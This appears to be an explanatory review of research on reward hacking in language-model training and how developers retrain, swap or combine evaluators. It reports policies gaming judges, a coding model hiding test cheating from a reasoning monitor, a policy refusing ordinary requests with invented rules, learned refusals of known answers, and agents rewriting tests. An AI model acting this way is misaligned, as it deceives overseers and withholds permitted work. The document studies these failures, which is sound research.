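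Ideally, the rounds would settle on a reward model that further retraining doesn't change. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees this for some prediction systems. One of its conditions is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the next round's data. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a slightly different reward can produce a very different policy, so retraining could still go wrong after four good rounds.

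### Restarting the policy

A better reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the last trained policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that restarted the policy but used the same mix of comparisons improved every round. One likely reason is that long training makes a policy's responses less varied. Reinforcement learning favors some of the policy's responses over others, so it can't improve the policy much when they are all alike. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady average gains but could not repair the worst runs.

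Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated refreshing assumes that each stage continues where the last one ended. The runs closest to that assumption did worst, which is a problem for the formula. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a policy that never restarts trains for 24,000 steps in total, while a restarted one never accumulates more than 6,000. Continuing might work better if the developer stopped each round before quality began to fall, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

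Restarting the policy also discards what it had learned correctly, which limits how far it can improve. Audit regulators can't restart a company, so a new auditor has to take it as the old one left it.

A policy restarted from scratch needs a reward model that can score the behavior of an untrained policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this with a simulated running robot. They trained a policy and a reward model together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. When the original policy trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better but the new policy performed worse, although the number of comparisons was the same. With longer training, nearly all the comparisons showed good running, so McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned little about the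 clumsy movements of an untrained policy.

This is a reason to keep early comparisons when restarting, although the effect did not appear in their simpler grid-based tasks. The effect may be weaker for language models because their training restarts from a model that already writes sensible text. Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies improved on the first round's results even when the reward model was trained on only the newest comparisons.

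A corrected reward model can also fail again. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired reward functions performed almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance fell when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the one used in the repair. This makes sense if a repair is reliable only for the kinds of behavior the policy reached during the repair.

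### A retrained reward model that failed again

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging attempt with a larger policy. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to reply to patients as a counselor, using a reward model that had learned from about 30,000 comparisons derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. They measured quality independently with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays 50 different patients and another grades the conversations from 1 to 6.

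The MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, at step 200, while the reward model's score kept rising. The policy had picked up verbal habits, such as beginning about 60% of its replies with "Okay", up from almost none.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model, using a list of 20 bad habits that a language model had compiled from a training run. They paired good and bad replies to the same conversation, all written during training. Each good reply showed none of the listed habits and had scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while each bad reply showed at least one habit. This gave them about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000.

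The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a new policy was trained against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. This new decline in quality is better evidence that the correction had failed than the tiny change in accuracy, because average accuracy may reveal little about the unusual replies that a heavily trained policy writes.

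Baldo and colleagues describe the new policy's exploits as mostly different from the old ones. Some were clearly new, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." or asking what a patient had noticed during an exercise the patient had not yet tried. But several habits appear on both lists in similar words, including asking several questions at once, restating what the patient had said before asking a question, and explaining the clinical reasoning at length. The retrained reward model therefore seems to have kept some old weaknesses and gained new ones. The abrupt endings may be a side effect of the correction, since many of the original habits made replies longer and the new pairs probably taught the reward model to prefer short ones.

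This may not have been a fair test of retraining, mainly because of where the new pairs came from. A language model identified the bad habits, and the old reward model's scores determined which of the remaining replies counted as good. No psychologist compared the new replies. The new pairs could therefore pass on any of the old reward model's errors that were not on the list of bad habits.

### Penalties that change during training

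Baldo and colleagues' preferred solution leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties while the policy trains. They call it Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their reward scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge then checks every response against the current list. A penalty leaves the list when none of the responses in a step trigger it. The policy trains on

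training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A counseling reply that scores 1.2 but opens with "Okay" and asks three questions at once might trigger two penalties that reduce its reward to 0.2. A plainer reply that scores 0.8 and triggers no penalties would then receive a higher reward.

They tested the method on counseling and on short stories, with a different benchmark for each.

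| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (1 to 6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling (1 to 6) | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score and reduced the later decline, so they did more than stopping early could have. Without them, the story-writing policy eventually put the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. The method also helped with the retrained reward model and in conversations where the policy wrote several replies.

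The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, which could have favored the method, but two other graders found similar or larger gains in the counseling task. A stronger objection is that most of the penalties targeted one of the five grading criteria, natural language free of repeated phrases and formulas, and about half of the average counseling gain came from that criterion. The other four criteria still improved by a worthwhile 0.19 to 0.35 points, but no human graded the replies.

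This approach is like a regulator keeping the same auditor and adding a specific check for each new trick, so it can only respond to tricks that have already appeared. In the counseling run, replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered them.

### How evaluator and policy can drift together

Retraining more often does not necessarily solve the problem. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a video generator whose reward model scored unfinished, noisy output, so that each video did not have to be generated in full. With a fixed reward model, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 updates, while the share of test videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%. Within a few hundred updates, the generator's output was unlike the data used to train the reward model. Su and colleagues argue that collecting new human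 labels in rounds would be too slow to keep up with the generator.

They instead retrained the scoring part of the reward model for ten steps before every generator update. Each step used three videos for a prompt: a preferred real one, a less-preferred real one and a newly generated one. The reward model learned to score the preferred real video above the other two. Including the less-preferred real videos forced it to learn something about quality, because comparing only real and generated videos would have taught it to tell the two apart.

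Even this was not enough by itself. In a version where the generator aimed for a fixed high score, the share of videos with motion first rose to between 84% and 90%, depending on the learning rate, and then collapsed to between 17% and 19%. The videos became nearly still, which improved their frame-to-frame consistency scores. The evaluator in this version was never out of date, but it and the generator still drifted together toward bad videos.

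The stable version changed only the generator's objective. It rewarded the generator for scoring up to the level of a real video for the same prompt, but no higher, and it pulled the generated video's internal features toward those of the real one. At step 600, 87% of the videos had noticeable motion, and average quality was the best of any version. The fixed target of 0.9 had pushed the generator to change at every step, because real and generated videos both scored around 0.55. The matching target removed that pressure on 44% of steps.

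The evidence for stability is limited because the stable run ended at step 600. One of the unstable runs still had 78% of videos in motion at step 400 and had collapsed by step 750. A longer run would show whether the anchor prevents the drift or only delays it. Matching real examples is also less useful when a developer wants a policy to outperform the available examples.

Gauthier and colleagues tried to stop the same drift by having the policy account for its effect on the next reward model. They approximated this effect with a penalty, because calculating it exactly takes too much computation for a large model. In a test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this produced better responses than ordinary repeated retraining. The method still depends on informative labels, because anticipating a correction is useful only if the next round of data will contain one.

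A policy may also learn to hide bad behavior from an improved evaluator. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a language model monitored a coding model's written reasoning and caught it cheating on tests. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, the coding model could learn to leave the cheating out of its reasoning and keep cheating. The penalties in Dynalize could have a similar effect if the policy found forms of a bad habit that the judge did not recognize.

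### An outdated evaluator that did no harm

Some outdated evaluators don't need replacing. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which facts had determined each decision, so the researchers knew the true score of every explanation. They then trained the same model against faulty evaluators, including a "stale" one that was missing one of the rules.

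Before training, the researchers measured each evaluator's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The model's true score started at 0.731.

| Evaluator used in training | Selection error | True score after training, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Stale, with one rule missing | 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
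| Random errors in 15% of the facts it reads | 0.14 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Rewards any list of facts sufficient to explain the decision | 0.21 | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The stale evaluator did about as well as the exact one, even though removing the most important rule changed about 10% of decisions. It also scored the trained model's explanations too low, by more than 0.3 on average. This did no harm because training depended on how each explanation compared with others for the same request. Suppose three explanations have true scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the stale evaluator gives them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In both cases the best is 0.2 above the average and the worst is 0.2 below it, so the model learns the same thing.

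The evaluator in the last row caused real damage because it never penalized irrelevant facts. In one run, the model went from citing about five of the ten available facts per explanation to almost nine. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same selection error, evaluators that overrate explanations did more damage than ones that underrate them. When they repeated the experiment with different software and models, the size of the damage varied widely, but the same pattern appeared and the stale evaluator was again harmless.

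However, the evaluator here was "stale" because it lacked a rule from the start. Its errors did not grow as the policy changed, unlike those of a reward model during long training. The experiment therefore supports refreshing an evaluator when it starts to misrank the policy's current responses, and leaving it alone if it is merely old or scores responses too low. Chatbot developers have no exact score to check the rankings against, so they would need people to rank a sample of recent responses.

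### What separates the successes from the failure

Wolf and colleagues and Baldo and colleagues disagree partly because they used different standards. Wolf and colleagues asked whether overoptimization decreased, while Baldo and colleagues asked whether it still happened. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, so it would not fully have met Baldo and colleagues' stricter standard.

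The experiments also differ in what the evaluator learned from and how often it changed.

| Experiment | New information | Time between updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 1,000 comparisons per round from the gold model | 6,000 steps | Less overoptimization, with gains flattening after three rounds |
| Baldo and colleagues, retrained reward model | 15,000 pairs built from listed habits and old scores | One update, between training runs | Quality fell again |
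| Baldo and colleagues, penalties | Habits identified by another language model | 5 steps | Higher quality and a smaller decline |
| Su and colleagues, fixed target | Real and newly generated videos | 1 step | Brief improvement, then collapse |
| Su and colleagues, matching target | The same, with real videos also guiding the generator | 1 step | Stable up to step 600 |

Fresh labels most likely explain the difference between the two retraining experiments. Wolf and colleagues' reward model received new judgments in every round from the same gold model that later graded the policy. These are the best conditions for retraining, because real annotators often disagree with each other and would provide weaker corrections. Baldo and colleagues' reward model received no new human judgments. This explanation could be tested directly by having psychologists compare a few thousand of the trained policy's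 replies and repeating the experiment with those labels.

The number of rounds probably matters less. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once, but Wolf and colleagues saw an improvement after their first retraining. Scale is harder to rule out. The counseling policy was about 85 times as large as Wolf and colleagues' policy, and a more capable policy may find new exploits faster. Gao and colleagues found that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimization curve, but their 2022 experiments used much weaker models.

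Timing matters in some cases. A video generator can start exploiting its reward model within a few hundred updates, too soon for a new round of human labels, and a verbal habit is easier to stop before it has spread to most replies. But Su and colleagues' evaluator learned from new samples before every update, and the generator still collapsed until real videos were also used to set its target. Frequent retraining keeps an evaluator up to date with the policy's outputs, but correcting its standard for good output requires outside information.

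## Experiments that swap or mix evaluators

A second evaluator can also supply outside information, and a developer who already has one doesn't need to pay for new labels. But it helps only if it doesn't make the mistakes the policy has learned to exploit. Researchers have begun to test this by using a second evaluator to rescore answers that the first scored too highly.

### How far exploits carry over to other judges

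Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school math problems, with a frozen judge as the only source of reward. The judge saw each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. No judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, and the weakest cut the smaller model's accuracy from 33% to 2%. Wang measured how convincing the wrong answers had become with a "fooled fraction":

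fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted after training − share accepted before) ÷ (1 − share accepted before)

A judge that accepted 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% afterward would score (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the judge now accepts every wrong answer, and a negative score means it accepts fewer than before.

Wang then took wrong answers that had fooled judges from Alibaba's Qwen family and gave them to a judge from Meta's Llama family. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Answers that had fooled two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The top of that range may be too high, because the automatic checker had marked some correct answers as wrong.

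Before any training, the Llama judge had accepted 45% of one policy's wrong answers and 54% of the other's. If the transfer scores start from those rates, it would still have accepted almost half of the answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge. So although the low scores seem encouraging for a swap, a new judge can avoid its predecessor's particular errors and still judge poorly.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found more transfer. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own judgments of its answers to similar problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then showed the answers to other judges. The last column of the table applies Wang's formula to the results.

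| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Accepted after training | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma (Google), 12 billion | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

The Llama judge's score falls within the range that Wang found for a smaller Llama model. But the Gemma judge, which also comes from a different company, did worse than two of the Qwen judges. Even the Llama judge would have made a weak successor. Zhou's figures imply that it accepted 65% of the trained policy's correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones, so its approval was little evidence that an answer was correct.

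These are unusually bad conditions for a judge. Zhou made the policy answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low and left it many wrong answers to make more convincing. When the policy could reason step by step, it got about 84% right, and its approval rate exceeded its accuracy by only about 9 points. Transfer between judges is probably a bigger problem on tasks the policy does badly.

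Developers should probably choose a successor by its accuracy on the current policy's answers rather than by its maker. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to have lower fooled fractions afterward. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 depending on the family. These results come from only 12 combinations of policy and judge.

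Strong judges can share weaknesses too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores and then trained policies against those judges. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning showed ordinary overoptimization. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the gold judge's scores rose along with theirs.

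But when the researchers read the outputs of a high-scoring policy, they found that it refused ordinary requests, cited invented rules to justify the refusals, and added text approving of its own response. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark that compares pairs of responses. GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A developer who had replaced the training judge with either of these stronger models would have seen high scores and no sign of the problem.

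The judges in this experiment were related, however. The training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company. When Liu and colleagues trained judges without that reasoning, policies trained against those judges no longer did well with the gold judge. This suggests that an exploit carries over more easily when one judge has learned to reason like the other.

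In Zhou's experiments, changing the judge's procedure helped much more than changing the model. The 4-billion-parameter judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was instructed to recompute the solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. An auditor does something similar by estimating a figure before looking at the client's. Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward. In that version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

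The method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare exactly, so it would not work directly for essays or counseling. On programming tasks, it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

### Habits that a new judge may not correct

A policy can also learn from a judge's errors to stop answering some questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. They ran this training 814 times with different judges and other graders.

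A judge's errors about individual answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from their own policy 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so swapping judges later would correct few errors of this kind.

A judge's errors spread much further when they affect a whole category. Before training, a Llama model knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia, that did not appear in its training questions. The 750 training questions included twelve about other former states that the model answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187. This change did not show in its overall accuracy or refusal rate.

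Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers. They used a grader that accepted about as many answers overall as the true answer key would. The model refused questions about 5% of the former capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all.

Yue and Vance's main experiments did not test whether a later swap would undo such a habit, but they give some reason to hope it would, because the model had retained the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for about 95% of the capitals it had refused to name.

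A new judge can reward only the responses that the policy produces. Training drew eight responses to each question and compared them. If all eight are "I don't know", they all earn 0.5 and the policy learns nothing from them. If the policy still answers such questions 2% of the time, at least one of the eight responses will be a real answer about 15% of the time. An accepted answer would earn twice as much as a refusal, so the habit of refusing could fade, but perhaps slowly. Restarting from the original model, the most reliable option in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, would avoid this delay because that model still answers.

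The new judge must also accept correct answers that the old one rejected. Yue and Vance compared four judges from different developers. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Strictness was part of the problem. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the researchers had set its threshold above 98%.

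Lowering the threshold might therefore do more than replacing the judge. But a lenient judge can also lead to more wrong answers. With one judge at its default threshold, the Llama model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it trained on the answer key. All these results concern short factual answers, and a policy may not generalize from a judge's low scores in the same way when it writes longer responses.

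### Using several judges together or in turn

A developer can also combine evaluators instead of replacing one. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed, nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

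Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models made better ensembles when they came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared a run and differed only in later training. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Models from one run start with the same learned representation of language, so they are likely to misjudge unfamiliar responses in the same way. Even the more varied ensembles failed against some exploits because all their members made similar errors.

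Zhou's results suggest that AI judges are fooled together more often than *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) implies. The guide still recommends ensembles of three to five reward models because exploits that fool one "rarely fool all". Zhou's panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three approved it. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterward, although the policy had trained only against the Qwen judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 24% and 47%. The judges therefore shared many errors even before training.

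Training against the whole panel raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, with no gain in accuracy. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. That judge is related to one of the panel's members, so an unrelated judge might have accepted fewer of them. Still, the result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which combining evaluators gave their shared errors more influence.

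A panel of judges can be more accurate than its members and still pass on their blind spots. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote, and the panel separated right answers from wrong ones better than a single judge did. With a strict threshold, however, it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states. The resulting policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

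A second model can instead act as a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic argued against the policy's answers to math problems before a weaker judge decided. The policy quickly learned to exploit the judge when there was no critic, but adding one kept the judge reliable throughout training and the policy reached a higher accuracy. This setup resembles a joint audit. However, the critic may also learn to mislead the judge, so the training needs constraints on both sides.

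Using judges in turn has a different weakness because the policy can exploit each judge's own errors while that judge is scoring it. A panel that requires agreement limits this by making the policy satisfy every judge at once.

A limited search of the research literature found no direct trial of replacing an evaluator on a schedule. The nearest method is *LASeR* (2024), which chooses among reward models with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and increasingly favors those that do well. It selects models by their results rather than on a schedule, so it too could favor a lenient evaluator.

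A direct trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could train copies of one policy for the same number of steps, using a single judge, two judges in turn, or the average of both judges' scores. They could then grade the policies on problems with known answers. Restarting the policy at the swap in some runs would help separate the benefit of the new judge from that of the restart.

### Random variation within one judge

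Varying what an evaluator checks is another way to make it less predictable, and it takes fewer resources. Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested removing a random part of the rubric at every training step. The judge scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. Similarly, an auditor might pick a random set of warehouses to visit each year so that the finance director can't learn which ones are safe to neglect.

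Suppose a rubric has six equally important criteria, two of them generic, such as clear language and good organization. A tidy response with no useful content meets only those two and always scores 2/6, or 0.33. If dropout removes three criteria at random, the response scores 0 a fifth of the time, 0.67 a fifth of the time and 0.33 otherwise. Its average score is still 0.33, but tidiness no longer reliably earns credit. Yang and colleagues show mathematically that dropout adds the most noise when a response's advantage depends on a single important criterion. They offer this as a motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of why it works.

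They trained models on medical and science questions using a cheap judge and checked the results with a stronger gold judge that cost about 20 times as much. The table gives the gold scores, in percent, for their largest model.

| Questions | Share of criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
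| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the late decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Using the full rubric and stopping near step 200 would have scored about ten points higher than the late average with dropout. Dropout therefore mainly limits the damage from training too long, which is still valuable to developers who can't afford a gold judge and don't know when quality has peaked. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse late results than dropping none.

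Duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria all reward good organization and each drops out half the time, all three disappear in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues improved results further by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit.

Randomly omitting parts of a rubric can't add something that the whole rubric lacks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which the rubric left out important flaws. Strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the original model. Replacing the judge while keeping the rubric would not have corrected the error.

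Developers could also rotate differently worded versions of a judge's instructions. The same limited search found no published test of this idea, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times, including with rules aimed at the exact trick their policy used, and the judge still failed to detect it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that short opening phrases with no content fooled judges from several model families under different prompt formats.

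Rewording the prompt may mostly change how strict a judge is. When Zhou gave Llama and Mistral judges a fixed set of programs, the judges rejected too many under a strict prompt and accepted too many under a lenient one. The instruction to write an answer before comparing worked because it changed the order of the judge's work. Rotating procedures might therefore be more useful than rotating wordings.

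### Predicting when to swap

A schedule needs some basis for its dates. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first, using measurements made before training. They studied 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as stray symbols or bare claims to be correct. For each one they calculated

exposure = responses per training step × share that use the trick × probability that the judge accepts it

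With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step on average, while one that always fools the judge but appears in 0.3% of responses is rewarded less than once.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and the trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in only six. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before a trick took hold. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs. The predicted trick was correct in nine, and in all nine it took hold within the predicted period.

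The conditions were artificial because the policy almost never produced these tricks naturally, so the researchers first taught it to use them occasionally. They also knew in advance which tricks to look for. A larger policy might find a trick that nobody has listed, such as the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Fixing one weakness at a time helped little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that had previously become dominant, and another became dominant only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Replacing the judge changes the acceptance rates of all the tricks at once and could delay this for longer, but only if the new judge also resists the second most successful trick.

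Before a swap, a developer should repeat the measurements with the current policy, because training has made the old exploit common. Suppose 80% of responses now use a trick that the new judge accepts 5% of the time, while it accepts 60% of ordinary responses. The trick still earns about ten rewards per step, more than in the earlier example. But the judge accepts 16% of all responses, so the trick does worse than average and training should discourage it. Lyu and colleagues propose a refined score that makes this comparison, and the trick's score would be negative.

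The same comparison explains why exploitation appeared only on hard problems in the experiments. When the policy rarely solves a problem, a trick that the evaluator accepts stands out from the other responses, so training reinforces it strongly. A developer deciding when to swap evaluators should therefore check the policy's responses to the hardest prompts first.

*SimHack* (2026) forecasts the timing more directly. It uses a few reference training runs to estimate how different kinds of behavior spread, then predicts when at least half of a new run's responses will exploit the reward. The researchers used its predictions to choose training prompts that delayed exploitation, but not to schedule a new judge. A developer who did schedule one this way would want to act well before the predicted step, because by then half the responses would already contain the exploit.

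## How AI developers update reward models in practice

In 2022, Anthropic was retraining its reward models about once a week, long before researchers tried to predict when a policy would start exploiting one. Other developers have since updated theirs with each new model version, when monitoring revealed a problem, or continuously during training. In their published accounts, developers explain their reasons for these practices better than they measure the effects.

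### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's cycle for updating reward models. The team trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. Then they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and new policies. Their reward models had become less well calibrated at high scores. They attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between good responses, which a policy trained to score highly would help supply. Trained policies also give less varied responses, so the team gave crowdworkers several versions at once. In each round, they trained a new policy instead of continuing to train the last one. Wolf and colleagues later found this to be the most reliable approach.

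Anthropic also ran a controlled test. It trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses, and another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among responses from early models, best-of-n sampling and later policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. Because the amount of data and the training settings were the same, this is unusually good evidence by the standards of company reports. It supports collecting fresh comparisons but doesn't show how often to do so.

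Meta gave a similar reason for its updates in *Llama 2* (2023). Reward models can quickly lose accuracy on responses from a newer policy, so Meta collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses before each round of training. Annotators delivered more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model. It kept older public datasets in the reward model's training data because they did no harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta also scored the policy with a second, more general reward model as a check. The two models' scores did not diverge, and Meta suggested that repeated updating might be the reason, though it had no version without updates for comparison.

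### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

A more recent paper from Meta, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), covers AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It describes 15 versions built between January 2024 and April 2025. The team repeatedly retrained its reward models on all the comparisons collected so far. The table shows the percentage of annotators' choices that four of these reward models predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

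| Latest data in the reward model | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Every reward model did much worse on comparisons collected after its training data, even those less than four weeks newer. Retraining restored accuracy on the new batch with almost no loss on the old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to annotation guidelines that hardly changed. Unlike an auditor in its first year with a client, each new reward model had the old comparisons to learn from.

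Changes in the policy may not be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. If they were, the September reward model should have done worse on December's comparisons than on October's, because later policies had moved further away, but it did equally well on both. The batches may also differ in their prompts or annotators. A reward model trained on a batch would learn those peculiarities too, so some of the restored accuracy would not carry over to new conversations.

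Retraining reward models did not prevent overoptimization at Meta. For each new version of its chat model, Meta measured how often the reward models preferred the new responses to the previous version's. With version 12, this win rate jumped to 70.7% on users' conversations but fell to 43.7% on internal ones. In a week-long trial with users, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two rates, as a warning sign, and aims for about 60%.

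This rule limits how far the policy can move between refreshes, and engagement rose again over the next three versions. But the 65% limit is based largely on one failure, and people may use a chatbot more without getting better answers.

### Answer checks and rubrics

Many training tasks no longer need a preference model. A program can compare a math answer with the known solution, or run tests on code. Baldo and colleagues describe such checks as standard where possible, because developers can train against them for much longer.

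According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 model, with fixed rules alone and deliberately avoided learned reward models. For R1 itself, it added learned preference rewards only in the last stage, which covered general tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy could still exploit the helpfulness reward model and become worse at complex reasoning. Using a learned reward model only in the last stage is an alternative to refreshing it, since the policy has less time to find its errors.

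Answer checks also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can guess the right answer and invent the reasoning, and that a coding agent can rewrite the tests. A correct answer may also have many valid phrasings. Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, trained its M1 model on more than 130,000 tasks that a program could check, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025). A further 25,000 tasks, including science questions with known answers that simple rules could not reliably match, needed a learned evaluator.

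For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly give a judge a rubric. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several methods that revise the rubrics during training, which also refreshes the evaluator. But rubrics can omit important flaws, and Baldo and colleagues cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate AI responses, even with a shared rubric. They argue that preference models remain valuable for work such as counseling and creative writing, because people can often recognize a better response without being able to say what makes it better.

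### Updating a judge during training

Moonshot AI updates its critic while the policy trains. Its Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, both writes responses and acts as the critic, comparing them using rubrics. In its announcement of the model, Kimi gives math and competitive programming as examples of tasks with checkable answers, and writing a research report as an example of a task that needs the critic.

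*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the critic keeps training on tasks whose answers can be checked. For example, if K2 writes two solutions to a math problem and a program finds that only the first is correct, the critic can learn to rank the first one higher. Moonshot trains the critic on the policy's latest responses, so its judgments stay current as the policy changes.

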